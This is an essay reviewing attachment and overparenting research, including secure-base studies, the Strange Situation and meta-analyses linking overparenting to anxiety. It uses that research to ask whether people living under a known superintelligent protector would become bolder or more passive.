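# Secure Base or Overprotective Parent: What Parenting Research Suggests About Living Under a Known Protector

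## The two models of parenting and the question about a guardian

Two largely separate fields of psychology study how a parent's protection affects a child. Attachment researchers have found that children explore more when someone they trust is available. Researchers on overparenting have found that children whose parents protect and manage them too closely tend to be more anxious and less autonomous. Both findings bear on whether people would grow bolder or more passive if they knew that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would protect them from harm. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has already compared such a system to a parent. In August 2025 he said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*.

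A known protector is a person or system that people know is able and willing to protect them from harm, such as a parent or a town's fire brigade. The guardian in the question is a superintelligent AI that protects humanity and whose existence and role are public. Nobody has lived under one, so the evidence has to come from existing protectors.

### Fear, comfort and exploration

John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, began working out attachment theory in the 1950s, after years of studying children separated from their mothers in hospitals and institutions. He proposed that people have a system, separate from feeding, for staying close to a particular individual, the attachment figure, whom they regard as better able to cope with the world. The system's biological function is protection. Many of his colleagues at the time believed that a baby loves its mother because she feeds it. Bowlby pointed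 out in *The Role of Attachment in Personality Development and Psychopathology* that if this were so, a child of a year or two would take readily to anyone with food, which children don't do.

Bowlby compared the attachment system to the one that regulates body temperature. The attachment system keeps the distance between child and parent within limits. When a child is frightened, tired or ill, it switches on, and she cries, reaches out or runs to her father. He picks her up and comforts her, which switches the system off, and she goes back to what she was doing.

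The child's return to exploring is what matters for the question about a guardian. Bowlby treated exploration (trying, learning and mastering new things) as a separate urge that pulls against attachment. A child wants closeness when frightened and wants to wander off when secure. The parent therefore affects exploration even when nothing is wrong, provided the child knows that the parent is within reach and will respond. Bowlby thought the same held for adults, and that staying near someone "known to be ready and willing to come to our aid in an emergency" is a good insurance policy at any age.

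He predicted from this that children cling when they doubt their protector. In his account, a child who is unsure whether her mother will respond dreads separation, while a child who is sure of it can forget about her for a while. A small observation in Ainsworth's *Infant—Mother Attachment* (1979) fits this account. Babies who responded well to being held also tended to respond well when their mothers put them down, and moved off to play. Ainsworth found no support for the belief that attachment interferes with independence.

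Bosmans, Van Vlierberghe and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Learning Theory Approach to Attachment Theory* that children come to trust a parent's help partly through conditioning. Each time a parent relieves a child's distress, the child goes through one learning trial, and after enough trials the parent becomes a safety signal, meaning that the parent's presence predicts relief. The child ends up with a script of getting into trouble, calling for help, being comforted and going back to play. If that is right, a protector becomes known mostly through its record of helping, and much less through announcing that help will come. That record can include help given to others. Waters and Cummings note in *A Secure Base From Which To Explore Close Relationships* that after infancy children also learn from watching how a parent supports the rest of the family.

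### Secure base and safe haven

Mary Ainsworth, the psychologist who did most to test Bowlby's ideas, brought the phrase "secure base" into attachment theory. A secure base is an attachment figure whose availability lets someone go out and explore. Being available means being reachable and responsive when help is wanted. A safe haven is an attachment figure to whom someone returns for comfort when distressed. The same parent usually serves as both. *Attachment to Mother and Father, Sleep, and Well-Being in Late Middle Childhood* (2023) found that children who saw a parent as a secure base tended to see that parent as a safe haven too.

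*The Dual Function Model of Attachment Security Priming* (2020) distinguishes a safe haven, which provides relief and reassurance, from a secure base, which makes exploration easier and promotes autonomy. Its central claim is that reminders of an attachment figure will often activate one function without the other. A person may also provide only one. A grandmother might be wonderful at comforting a child who fell from a tree, but also beg the child never to climb it again. This distinction matters for a guardian because most descriptions of protection describe rescue. A system that reliably rescued people from disasters would act somewhat like a safe haven, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone more adventurous.

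Waters and Cummings make a related complaint that researchers in their field have fixated on attachment as an emergency response, when Bowlby and Ainsworth also meant it to explain people's confidence in mastering ordinary surroundings. The theory assumes that one system handles both, but Waters and Cummings say this still needs testing and that contrary evidence might require significant changes to the theory.

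Blatz and Bowlby also disagreed about how long a person should need such a figure. Ainsworth took the idea from William Blatz, her teacher at the University of Toronto. As Ainsworth and Bowlby (1991) recount in *An Ethological Approach to Personality Development*, Blatz held that small children can feel secure only by relying on their parents, but that a mature adult should be fully emancipated from them. Adults should meet their remaining need for security with a partner of the same generation, each serving as a secure base for the other. Bowlby saw nothing regressive in lifelong attachment. On Blatz's view, a guardian would suit adults poorly however well it behaved, because they would rely on it for protection without protecting it in return.

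### Overparenting and why it might do harm

Overparenting, or helicopter parenting, is help, control and protection beyond what suits the child's age. Whether an act counts as overparenting therefore depends largely on how old the child is. Tying a child's shoes is care at age two but probably overparenting at twelve.

The word covers several habits that a parent can have separately. The father of a sixteen-year-old girl may solve her problems in advance, for instance by phoning the school about a timetable clash she hasn't noticed yet. He may overprotect her, which means shielding her from risks she could manage, for instance by forbidding her to take the bus that all her classmates take. He may direct her too much, standing over her homework and telling her which question to do next. Or he may take over, rewriting her essay while she is still working on it.

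We have no reason to expect these to do the same amount or kind of damage. She loses some practice at getting around if she doesn't take the bus. Her father's work on her essay also deprives her of practice, and she may conclude that he thought she couldn't write it. Taking over a task or heavily directing it is a form of interference, which means stepping into someone's activity when they neither want nor need help. The phone call to the school is harder to classify, because she may never learn that he made it.

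Researchers usually turn to self-determination theory, developed by the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, to explain why overprotective parenting might hurt children. Deci and Ryan hold that people need three things to thrive: autonomy, the sense that they choose their own actions; competence, the sense that they are effective at what they do; and relatedness, the sense that they are close to others who care. Children have little room for autonomy when a parent decides everything. If a parent does everything for them, they also miss the practice that builds skill and the successes that would show them they have it. The effect on relatedness is less clear, because some children may take constant help as love and others come to resent it.

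In this theory, a person can be autonomous while relying on others. A student who asks her mother to proofread an application, for example, is relying on her mother by her own choice. Deci and Ryan recommend that parents provide autonomy support, which means encouraging children to choose, try and solve problems for themselves. A parent can do that while remaining entirely available. So the theory treats protection as harmful only when the protector takes away a person's choices and successes.

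In some families that look overprotective, a child is so close to his mother that he has trouble making a life outside the home. Bowlby thought that in most cases the mother had grown up anxious and was using the child as her own attachment figure, so that the child was looking after her. Others said that such mothers overindulged their children. If Bowlby was right about even some of these families, a parent's anxiety can produce both the closeness and the child's difficulties, and an observer who blamed the protection would be mistaken.

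### Four kinds of protector

Ainsworth's measurements suggest that a secure base and a helicopter parent differ in more than how much they protect, and that the question about a guardian is therefore not only how much protection it gives. *Maternal Sensitivity Scales*, the set of nine-point rating scales she wrote for her study of families in Baltimore, has separate scales for availability and interference. A mother scored high on availability if she was aware of her baby and responded to him, whether or not she responded well. She scored badly on interference if she kept interrupting what he was doing, either by physical force or by being "at" him most of the time with instructions.

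Ainsworth observed that the two scales were related but far from interchangeable. Some interfering mothers alternated between interrupting the baby and ignoring him, while others were aware of him at every moment. Splitting each scale in two gives four kinds of protector, which a parent at a playground can illustrate.

| | Restrained | Intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| **Available** | Sits on a bench nearby, looks up when the child calls, and comes over if she is stuck. | Stands under the climbing frame and places the child's feet on every rung. |
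| **Absent** | Is absorbed in a phone and doesn't respond, whether the child is climbing or crying. | Ignores the child for half an hour, then lifts her off the frame in mid-climb because it is time to go. |

"Absent" here means unavailable. The parent with the phone may be three metres away.

The secure base of attachment theory belongs in the top left cell and the typical helicopter parent in the top right. Both are available, so a fair test of intrusion would compare available parents who interfere with available parents who don't. A study that compares overparented children with everyone else combines the remaining cells, and neglected children in the comparison group could make intrusion look less harmful than it is. A guardian that did what its name implies would be available almost by definition, so the open question for people living under one would be whether it interfered.

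The grid can miss a parent who overprotects by removing risks in advance. Ainsworth gave her best ratings to mothers who rarely had to step in because they had already arranged the house, with gates across the stairs and dangerous objects out of reach. Even a restrained mother, she noted, will grab a baby who is heading for unguarded stairs, and a gate makes that unnecessary. This seems right for a one-year-old. But the scale measures interruptions, so it doesn't detect when a parent has removed so many risks that there is nothing left to interrupt. A child in a house with no stairs doesn't need to be stopped from climbing them, but never learns how. A guardian with great control over people's surroundings could overprotect them in this way without ever interrupting anyone.

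Ainsworth also saw a difficulty with mothers who had interfered so much that their babies had become passive. These babies no longer reached for the bottle or explored the floor, so their mothers no longer had reason to restrain them. Anyone observing such a pair for the first time would see a calm baby and a mother who held back. Ainsworth told her raters to score only the interference they could see and to trust that ratings from earlier months would reflect the earlier interference.

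### Three outcomes that can come apart

Researchers in these fields measure at least three things when they ask how a protected child is doing. The first is exploration while the protector is present. In *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation*, Ainsworth and Bell (1970) observed 56 one-year-olds in a laboratory procedure called the Strange Situation and found that the mother's presence encouraged exploration and her absence reduced it. People often cite this result as evidence for the secure base. It does support that model, but on its own it is also consistent with the mother being a crutch.

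To tell whether a protector is a secure base or a source of dependence, researchers have to measure competence when the protector is absent. Much of the classic evidence only approximates this test. In her 1979 review, Ainsworth reported that securely attached infants later persisted longer at hard problems. They were also better at getting and accepting their mothers' help with those problems, so their mothers were evidently present. Their persistence is therefore better evidence of how children do with a protector than of how they do without one.

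The third outcome is anxiety or wellbeing over time. Bosmans and colleagues report that insecure attachment predicts more anxiety, low mood and aggression across the lifespan. They add that the size of the effects suggests insecure attachment is a setting in which other risks develop, rather than a disorder in itself.

These outcomes need not go together. A boy may climb higher than any of his friends while his father stands below, refuse to climb at all when his father is away, and be cheerful both times. Whether he seems bold depends on whether his father is there. With a guardian that never left, his refusal might never come to light, and asking how people would manage alone could seem pointless. The question would matter if the guardian failed or withdrew. Some people would care about the answer regardless, because they think adults should be able to run their own affairs whether or not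 they ever have to.

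## What secure-base caregivers do: observation of infants and couples

Ainsworth developed her idea of a secure base largely by observing families at home. In Baltimore in the 1960s, she and her assistants followed 26 families through the baby's first year, visiting about every three weeks for about four hours. They gave the mothers no tasks and wrote down what happened when the baby cried, crawled off or reached for something breakable. Waters and Cummings treat this kind of observation as the standard against which researchers should check every other measure of attachment. In their view, a secure child uses a parent skilfully as a secure base over time and in many settings, which is hard to see in a single afternoon.

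### Cooperation and interference at home

Ainsworth's scale ran from interference to cooperation, so a mother couldn't get a top score merely by leaving her baby alone. Ainsworth gave the highest ratings to mothers who treated the baby as a separate person with his own wishes and who, when they had to stop him, won his cooperation. At bedtime, such a mother might slow down the game they were playing and make the trip upstairs part of it. An interfering mother would pick him up mid-game because it was seven o'clock. Both mothers get the baby to bed at about the same time, so the scale doesn't measure how firmly a mother insists.

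The babies whom Ainsworth later classed as secure tended to have mothers who had scored well on both cooperation and availability. Mothers of insecure babies had interfered more. In a related analysis of the same families, Stayton, Hogan and Ainsworth (1971) found that babies obeyed more readily when their mothers were sensitive and cooperative. The number of commands a mother gave and how often she physically stepped in made no clear difference.

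A baby's temperament could explain both his confidence and his mother's good score, which weakens this evidence. A placid baby who plays happily gives his mother little to interrupt. Research shows that older children influence how their parents treat them, so this concern has some empirical support.

Bell and Ainsworth (1972) divided the year into quarters to see which came first, mothers' ignoring or babies' crying. Mothers who ignored crying in one quarter tended to have babies who cried more in the next, and Bell and Ainsworth concluded that quick responses don't spoil a child. Gewirtz and Boyd disputed their analysis in 1977. When van IJzendoorn and Hubbard repeated the study with 50 Dutch families in 2000, babies whose mothers ignored more of their early crying went on to cry less often. So the evidence that prompt help makes babies less demanding is weaker than its reputation. The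 evidence that prompt help goes along with security is somewhat better.

### The Strange Situation

Home visits take hundreds of hours, so Ainsworth also devised the Strange Situation, which takes about twenty minutes. It takes a one-year-old through a series of increasingly stressful episodes in an unfamiliar room with toys. Each episode after the first lasts about three minutes, and the experimenters end a separation early if the baby becomes too upset.

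| Episode | Who is in the room | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mother, baby, experimenter | The experimenter shows them the room and leaves. |
| 2 | Mother, baby | The mother sits down and the baby is free to explore. |
| 3 | Mother, baby, stranger | The stranger sits quietly, chats with the mother, then approaches the baby. The mother slips out. |
| 4 | Stranger, baby | First separation. |
| 5 | Mother, baby | The mother returns, comforts the baby and settles him with the toys. She then says goodbye and leaves. |
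| 6 | Baby | Second separation, with the baby alone. |
| 7 | Stranger, baby | The stranger comes in and offers comfort. |
| 8 | Mother, baby | The mother returns and picks the baby up. |

In episode 2, the mother is instructed to respond if her baby comes to her but not to direct his play, so for those few minutes a mother who hovers at home behaves much like one who doesn't. If the babies nevertheless explore differently, most of the difference must come from their expectations of their mothers or their own temperaments. The procedure is therefore a reasonable test of how children behave with a protector whose past behavior they know, but it reveals little about what happens while a protector is interfering.

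Van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg (1988) pooled nearly 2,000 Strange Situations from eight countries and found that 65 per cent of the babies were securely attached. A secure baby examines the toys, glances back at his mother and perhaps brings her one. He may or may not cry when she leaves. When she returns, he goes to her or greets her, calms down quickly and goes back to playing.

Avoidant babies play too, but they pay their mothers little attention, seldom protest when they leave, and turn away or carry on with the toys when they come back. Resistant babies often stay close from the start and explore little even in episode 2. They become very distressed during the separations, and at reunion they reach for their mothers and angrily push them away. Researchers later added a group of disorganised babies. Whipple, Bernier and Mageau (2011) describe these babies as having no clear strategy for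 coping with stress and say they may seem contradictory or fearful when the parent returns.

Counting toys can be a misleading way to measure exploration, because many avoidant babies would look as bold as secure babies, or bolder. Sroufe and Waters (1977) found that avoidant babies' heart rates stayed high after their mothers came back, even while the babies seemed absorbed in the toys. Some of their play was apparently a way of coping with distress. Observers of people under a guardian could make the same mistake if they took the number of new businesses and expeditions as a sign that people felt safe.

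A better measure might be how well a child explores. In *The Ability to Negotiate the Environment*, the psychologist Jude Cassidy (1986) studied whether toddlers could move around safely, judge their own weight and balance, and begin to foresee the consequences of their movements. Secure toddlers did these things better. A child can only learn where her balance fails by testing it, so an overprotective parent who prevents every stumble keeps her from learning this.

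### How secure children manage without the parent

The separations in the Strange Situation are a poor test of a child's independence. Secure babies often cry harder than avoidant ones when their mothers leave. Nobody expects a one-year-old to manage without a parent, so their crying isn't a failing.

Preschool is a fairer test of dependence. Sroufe, Fox and Pancake (1983) observed 40 children aged four and five in a classroom without their mothers. Other researchers had assessed the children's attachment in infancy. Those who had been insecure as babies, whether avoidant or resistant, sought more contact and attention from their teachers, who rated them as more dependent. This is most striking for the avoidant children, who had looked the most self-sufficient at twelve months. Whipple and colleagues cite a broader body of research in which children with secure histories were less dependent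 and more persistent at various ages.

That is the best evidence so far that a secure base doesn't foster dependence, though the children still had available adults in their teachers. It also doesn't show that the early relationship alone was responsible, because parents who are sensitive when a child is one are often still sensitive when she is four.

Belsky and Fearon (2002) partly separated the effects of early attachment from those of later care. They used a large American study that had assessed children's attachment at 15 months, their mothers' sensitivity at 24 months, and a range of social and cognitive skills at 36 months. Secure children who then received sensitive care did best. But insecure children who later received sensitive care scored higher on every outcome than secure children who later received insensitive care. A protector's early record seems to matter less if its behaviour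 changes, at least over these two years.

### Whether presence is enough

In *Mother's Presence Is Not Enough* (1981), James Sorce and Robert Emde tested whether a mother provides a secure base just by being in the room. They brought 15-month-olds and their mothers into a playroom. Some mothers were absorbed in reading, while others sat without reading and were free to respond. Both groups were equally close to their babies, and neither was supposed to direct the play.

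Babies whose mothers weren't reading explored more and showed more pleasure. Because the experimenters decided which mothers would read, the babies' temperaments are unlikely to explain the difference. In the first section's grid of four protectors, this experiment compares the parent on the bench who looks up with the one who is absorbed in a phone. It is one of the few studies in this literature that change availability while leaving interference low.

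The experiment lasted minutes, and the reading mothers had presumably been responsive at other times. Their babies still played less, even though they had good reason to expect help in an emergency. So a protector's reputation for stepping in when something goes badly wrong may not be enough to encourage exploration, if people also want some sign that it is paying attention now. The finding is limited to toddlers, who need to look at their mothers to find out whether they are available. An adult could believe that a guardian was attentive without checking.

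### How much sensitivity explains

Most researchers since Ainsworth have measured sensitivity, meaning how well a caregiver notices a child's signals, interprets them correctly, and responds promptly and suitably. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn (1997) combined 21 studies of 1,099 mother–child pairs that had used both the Strange Situation and observations of sensitivity. They found a correlation of 0.24 between sensitivity and security, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This was far weaker than Ainsworth's own small sample had suggested. They called sensitivity an important condition of secure attachment but not the only one, and found that several other aspects of parenting mattered about as much.

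A 2024 meta-analysis by Madigan and colleagues used much more data and found a correlation between sensitivity and security of 0.25, close to the earlier estimate. It combined 174 studies covering 22,914 caregiver–child pairs. The correlation was 0.26 for mothers and 0.21 for fathers, a difference that could be due to chance. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in sensitivity account for about 6 per cent of the differences in security. The figure may be this low partly because sensitivity was measured crudely, since the correlation was stronger in studies that observed caregivers for longer.

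Another part of the reason may be that sensitivity covers too much. A mother loses points for ignoring her baby and also for interrupting him when he is content. A correlation with the total score doesn't show which of these matters more, and the difference between a secure base and an overprotective parent depends on that. Whipple and colleagues began to separate them by scoring how far mothers supported their toddlers' autonomy during a challenging task. These scores improved the prediction of attachment security even after the researchers controlled for general sensitivity.

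Woodhouse, Scott, Hepworth and Cassidy (2020) replaced sensitivity with what they called secure base provision. They studied 83 low-income, ethnically diverse American mothers and their infants, observing the mothers' care several times during the first year and then assessing the babies' attachment. They coded mainly whether a mother eventually met her baby's needs, and gave little weight to whether she responded quickly or in tune with the baby's mood.

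When a baby cries, his mother's job is to soothe him, typically by holding him against her chest until he has fully calmed down. She can still score well if she first offers a rattle and lectures him, as long as she eventually soothes him. The rest of the time, she should let him carry on with what he is doing. She loses credit if she cuts his exploration short or plays so roughly that he starts to cry, but not if she is protecting him from a real danger.

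Woodhouse and colleagues reported that secure base provision predicted attachment, with an effect eight times the size of the one earlier research had found for sensitivity in low-income families. They also reported that mothers needed to get it right only about half the time. These results offer some support for the idea that a caregiver should comfort a child and then let the child explore. But they need replication, because the effect is so much larger than usual, the sample was only 83 families, and the team that tested the measure also invented it. The score also combines soothing with letting the baby explore, so we can't tell from it how much harm interruption does by itself.

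### Husbands and wives

A guardian would mostly be protecting adults, and the most direct study of what a secure base does for adults is *Relationship Influences on Exploration in Adulthood* (2010), by Brooke Feeney of Carnegie Mellon University and Roxanne Thrush. In two sessions, 167 married couples reported how they dealt with each other's goals and explorations, then took part in a videotaped exploration activity. Independent observers coded the recordings.

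Feeney and Thrush split secure-base support into availability, non-interference and encouragement. An encouraging spouse shows approval of what the other is trying to do. In ordinary marriages, a spouse can provide some of these without the others. A husband may sit beside his wife for every driving lesson and be glad she is learning, but keep grabbing the wheel.

All three strongly predicted how people explored. Feeney and Thrush also found that differences in attachment predicted who gave and who received this kind of support. The first finding is the closest the literature comes to a list of what a secure base needs, and that list includes restraint as well as availability.

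The couples study can't show that the spouses' restraint caused the good exploration, because confident explorers, like placid babies, give their partners little reason to step in. If a woman fumbles with a puzzle and sighs, her husband will probably start pointing at pieces. The explorers' own attachment also helped to predict the support they received, which adds to the suspicion that their behavior influenced their spouses'.

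One way around this is to control whether the partner is present. In an experiment with 86 couples, researchers randomly assigned people to try meditation, an unfamiliar activity, either alone or with their romantic partner. People who were more anxious about their relationships spent less time meditating when they were alone. But Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *When Collaborating in Constructive Task With Spouse*, describe anxious partners as less available and more interfering, and note that people with a highly anxious partner could feel less positive after meditating with that partner than after meditating alone. The experimenters couldn't randomly assign anxious partners, so the link between a partner's anxiety and how people felt is only a correlation.

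In another study, about 99 couples at a large Midwestern university discussed a conflict and their goals together, then went to separate rooms where each person could explore five puzzle games. The researchers predicted that insecure partners would give worse support and that the people they supported would explore less well as a result. The results mostly did not support this. One null result with puzzle games does not refute the secure-base idea, but it concerns the situation where we would most like to see a benefit, when the protector has left the room.

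In an earlier study of a similar question, *The Dependency Paradox in Close Relationships* (2007), Feeney argued that people become more independent when their partners accept their dependence. This extends Bowlby's prediction about clinging children to couples. She found that people whose partners accepted their need for support functioned more independently, including at a follow-up six months later.

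The alternative explanation is that some people are easy to support because they rarely ask for it. A partner may accept one request a month but lose patience with one an hour. It helps that support was measured six months before the outcome, but people who were relatively independent at the start are also likely to be so six months later. Nobody has randomly assigned people to spouses who accept their dependence, though I would expect some of the effect to survive such a test.

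Encouragement may matter most when someone is deciding whether to take a risk. In a 2017 study by Feeney and her colleagues, 163 married couples came to the laboratory, and one spouse from each couple chose between solving an easy puzzle and competing for a prize by giving a speech. Carnegie Mellon University reports that people with encouraging spouses were substantially more likely to compete than those whose spouses expressed doubts. The most supportive spouses were enthusiastic and reassuring, and talked about what their partners might gain.

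Six months later, the people who had competed reported more personal growth, happiness and wellbeing. They probably also take on challenges at home, or were happier to begin with, since one speech in a laboratory is unlikely to have had this effect. Their choice to compete is the more useful result. It suggests that a protector who only stands ready may be leaving out something that gets people to try.

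There is also some evidence that people don't need the protector in the room when they make such choices. Scientific American reported on experiments by Luke, Sedikides and Carnelley (2012) in which people who recalled a close, positive relationship became more willing to choose novel activities such as foreign travel. The researchers' explanation was that thinking about such a relationship makes people feel more energetic. However, participants only reported their willingness to travel, and they recalled people they already loved.

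### Whether the pattern is American

The researchers behind most of these studies worked in countries that prize independence. Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and colleagues (2000) argued in *Attachment and Culture* that the theory itself reflects this. They accepted that babies everywhere form attachments, but objected that attachment researchers had treated three further ideas as universal: that sensitive care produces security, that secure children become socially competent, and that security leads to exploration. They considered the content of all three Western and used Japan to show how different it could be.

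They argued that people in Japan value accommodation, emotional closeness and *amae*, a trusting reliance on another's indulgence. A secure Japanese child might therefore show security by depending comfortably on his mother, without exploring much more. They also claimed that Americans and Japanese have different ideas of sensitive care. American mothers tend to wait for a baby's signal and then respond, which lets him take the lead. Japanese mothers more often anticipate his needs and act before he signals them.

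Keiko Takahashi (1986) used the Strange Situation to test 60 babies in Sapporo, Japan, and classed about a third as resistant and none as avoidant. Many of these babies had seldom been away from their mothers, so being left alone in a strange room was a much greater shock to them than to American babies. Distressed babies explore less even if they are securely attached, so the result may reflect the procedure more than Japanese attachment.

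Other researchers replied in 2001. Van IJzendoorn and Sagi accused Rothbaum's team of ignoring much of the cross-cultural evidence. Kiyomi Kondo-Ikemura, a Japanese attachment researcher, thought the evidence was too thin to support the team's conclusions about Japan. Posada and Jacobs defended the universality of secure-base behaviour. An earlier study by Posada and others had asked mothers in seven countries, including Japan, to describe an ideal child. The mothers' descriptions resembled the experts' description of a secure child.

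The replies to Rothbaum seem right that children in Japan also use their mothers as a secure base. They are less convincing against his narrower point that cultures may differ in how much exploration they want from a secure child and in what they count as exploring. Even if infants in every country set out from their mothers and come back, they may not all grow up to be equally independent.

In *A Secure Base for Entrepreneurship*, Segal, Mikulincer and colleagues (2023) surveyed adults in Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom about their close relationships and their enterprising tendencies, such as willingness to take calculated risks. More secure people scored as more enterprising in all three countries, though in the United Kingdom only anxiety about relationships was linked to the score, not avoidance of closeness. The Singapore result is evidence against the idea that the link is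 purely Western, but it doesn't settle the matter, because people filled in the questionnaires at a single sitting and the enterprise scale was built around individual achievement and autonomy. In the Israeli sample of 245, the two attachment scores together explained 10 per cent of the variation in enterprise. They didn't predict need for autonomy, which the scale measured with items such as rarely wanting assistance, so the more secure people were more enterprising but no more averse to help.

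In Beijing, Wang and colleagues gave 49 older couples, married for 42 years on average, five minutes to build a scene together in a tray of sand with miniature figures. They expected people who avoided closeness to explore less happily. Instead, avoidant people enjoyed the task more, while their spouses showed more distress, which an observer watching only the avoidant spouse would have missed. The result could be due to age as easily as culture, because people tend to become more self-reliant as they get older.

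Rothbaum's contrast between caregivers who wait for a signal and those who act before one applies most directly to a guardian. A system that removed dangers before anyone noticed them would resemble the anticipating mother, much as Ainsworth's stair gates do. If the Japanese account is correct, many people would experience such protection as ordinary devotion. Others would feel that it had taken a decision away from them. Surveys of overparenting across cultures have only begun to produce evidence on whether such protection would also leave those who see it as devotion less able to cope alone.

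## How strongly overparenting goes with anxiety: surveys and meta-analyses

Researchers on overparenting mostly use questionnaires, usually given to people of about twenty, and compare the answers with scores for anxiety or depression. Ainsworth's observers, by contrast, spent hundreds of hours in families' homes. Questionnaires let researchers study thousands of people cheaply, and several teams have pooled the results in meta-analyses. Overparented people tend to be slightly more anxious. Some specific features of parenting correlate more strongly with distress or wellbeing than overparenting as a whole does.

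### What the questionnaires ask

Respondents rate how much they agree with a list of statements. Typical ones are that a parent makes important decisions for them, steps in to settle their arguments with roommates, or never believed they could manage alone. The researchers combine the answers into a single score.

The statement about belief differs from the other two, which describe things a parent did, such as settling a quarrel. A student has to infer her parent's lack of faith, and she may infer it more readily if she already feels low. The single score also doesn't show what the parent does. A father who phones the school about every timetable clash could score the same as one who rewrites every essay.

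The questionnaires also differ. Zhang and Ji (2023), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, counted more than ten published ones and warned against assuming that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name. They left out most research on overprotection because those studies used different definitions and measures. The omission matters for the question about a guardian, because shielding people from danger is the part of overparenting a guardian would be most likely to do.

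### Who fills them in

Whether researchers find any link between overparenting and anxiety depends heavily on whom they ask. Zhang and Ji grouped their correlations by who rated the parenting and who rated the symptoms.

| | Correlation with anxiety | Correlation with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Child rated the overparenting | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Parent rated the overparenting | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Child rated the symptoms | 0.15 | 0.16 |
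| Parent rated the symptoms | −0.13 | −0.12 |

The bottom row is based on only four correlations for each outcome, so it could easily change. The row for parents who rated their own overparenting is based on more, 22 for anxiety and 23 for depression, and shows almost no link with either.

An anxious student may remember ordinary help as meddling, so the correlation could appear even if her parents behaved like everyone else's. At the same time, parents may also fail to notice that they are meddling. Zhang and Ji suggest that overparenting parents tend to see what they do as good for the child because they mean well.

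The link could also arise because people who give high ratings on one questionnaire tend to give high ratings on the next. Zhang and Ji doubt this, because the link was not reliably stronger when the same person had filled in both. Their own figures make that doubt hard to accept. Children rated the anxiety in 97 of the 101 correlations, so the link disappeared in the cases where a parent had rated the overparenting and the child had nearly always rated the anxiety.

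Researchers can avoid the problem by watching parents instead of asking about them. Greco and Morris found in 2002 that parents' descriptions of their own control only weakly match what observers see. *The relation between child and parent anxiety and parental control* (2008) pooled 23 studies in which observers had rated how controlling parents were. The link with children's anxiety was 0.58 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.28. That is clearly stronger than the questionnaire results, so the link can't exist only in anxious people's memories. Part of it may still come from anxious children making their parents more controlling.

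### How large the link is

Zhang and Ji pooled 52 articles covering 20,357 people and found that overparenting had a correlation of 0.14 with anxiety and 0.15 with depression. The correlation was 0.19 for a looser category of inward distress that included stress and worry. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health*, pooled 44 studies and found correlations of 0.16 for anxiety and 0.20 for depression. The two teams drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

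Squaring a correlation of 0.16 gives about 0.026, so differences in overparenting account for under 3 per cent of the differences in anxiety. Psychologists often turn a correlation into a two-by-two display, which adds half the correlation, here 8 percentage points, to 50 per cent for one group and subtracts it for the other. Among 200 people, 58 of the 100 with the higher overparenting scores would be in the more anxious half, compared with 42 of the other 100.

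| | Above the median for anxiety | Below the median for anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heavily overparented people | 58 | 42 |
| 100 others | 42 | 58 |

The table makes a small correlation easy to picture but exaggerates its size. It treats overparenting and anxiety as either high or low, though both are matters of degree, and assumes the correlation stays at 0.16 after that split. If both scores follow a bell curve and a researcher splits them at the median, the counts are closer to 55 and 45. Even in the most overparented tenth of people, only about 61 in 100 would be above the median for anxiety. Many people above the median have no anxiety disorder, and the table would look the same if children's anxiety made their parents hover.

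These averages also combine results that vary widely, and some researchers found no link between overparenting and anxiety. In Zhang and Ji's data, chance differences between samples explained only about a fifth of the variation among the anxiety correlations. The rest came from differences between studies and within them, such as which parent the researchers studied or which scale they used. Mothers' overparenting, for example, was more strongly correlated with anxiety (0.16) than fathers' was (0.10).

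Published studies may overstate the effect if weak results tend to go unpublished, but it is hard to tell whether they do. Zhang and Ji found signs of such a bias, yet the unpublished studies they included showed a stronger link with anxiety (0.19) than the published ones (0.11), which they attributed to the unpublished studies' lower quality. When Hu and colleagues used a standard method to fill in studies that seemed to be missing, their estimate for anxiety rose from 0.16 to 0.19. Neither analysis gives much reason to think that the real correlation is far outside 0.1 to 0.2.

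### What a survey taken once can show

Vigdal and Brønnick (2022), in *A Systematic Review of "Helicopter Parenting"*, reviewed 38 studies of anxiety and depression and judged how well each could support a causal claim. In 33 of them, the researchers surveyed people only once. In 31, they relied only on reports from the children, some of whom were well into adulthood. Heider and colleagues, for instance, asked 8,813 European adults with an average age of 47 to rate their parents. None of the 38 teams observed the parents. Most found a link, but Vigdal and Brønnick concluded that the evidence was not good enough to show that helicopter parenting comes before the anxiety, let alone causes it.

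Surveys like these can still show that overparenting and anxiety go together in many places, roughly how closely, and which kinds of parenting are most closely linked to anxiety. They can also provide evidence against strong claims. For example, if overparenting were the main reason young people are anxious, a correlation of about 0.15 would be very surprising, unless the questionnaires measured overparenting extremely badly.

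A survey taken once can't show whether overparenting made the child anxious or the child's anxiety made the parents overprotective. It also can't rule out a common cause, such as a dangerous neighbourhood or an anxious temperament that runs in the family. Most of these surveys measure only how anxious people feel in general, so they provide little evidence about how people cope when the parent is away.

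### Control, autonomy and warmth

Overparenting scores combine many habits, so a weak overall link with anxiety could hide a stronger link with one of them. *Examining the association between parenting and childhood anxiety* (McLeod and colleagues, 2007) examined different kinds of parenting separately. Across 47 studies, parenting as a whole accounted for 4 per cent of the variance in children's anxiety (how much anxiety differs from child to child). Control had a stronger link than rejection, and the differences were much larger when those two categories were split further. Autonomy-granting, which is close to autonomy support, accounted for 18 per cent of the variance, and warmth for less than 1 per cent.

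Parental warmth alone seems to predict very little about how anxious a child will be, and a warm parent can also be intrusive. This complicates the idea that a guardian needs above all to care about people, which Hinton's talk of maternal instincts might suggest. Warmth may matter more for other kinds of distress. The National Elf Service's *How does parenting impact on the emotional wellbeing of children*, a summary for clinicians, describes a review by Yap and Jorm of research on children aged 5 to 11. In the studies that followed children over time, warmth was linked to depression and autonomy-granting to anxiety, both at a medium level. Overall, though, parenting seemed to make only small contributions to such problems at that age.

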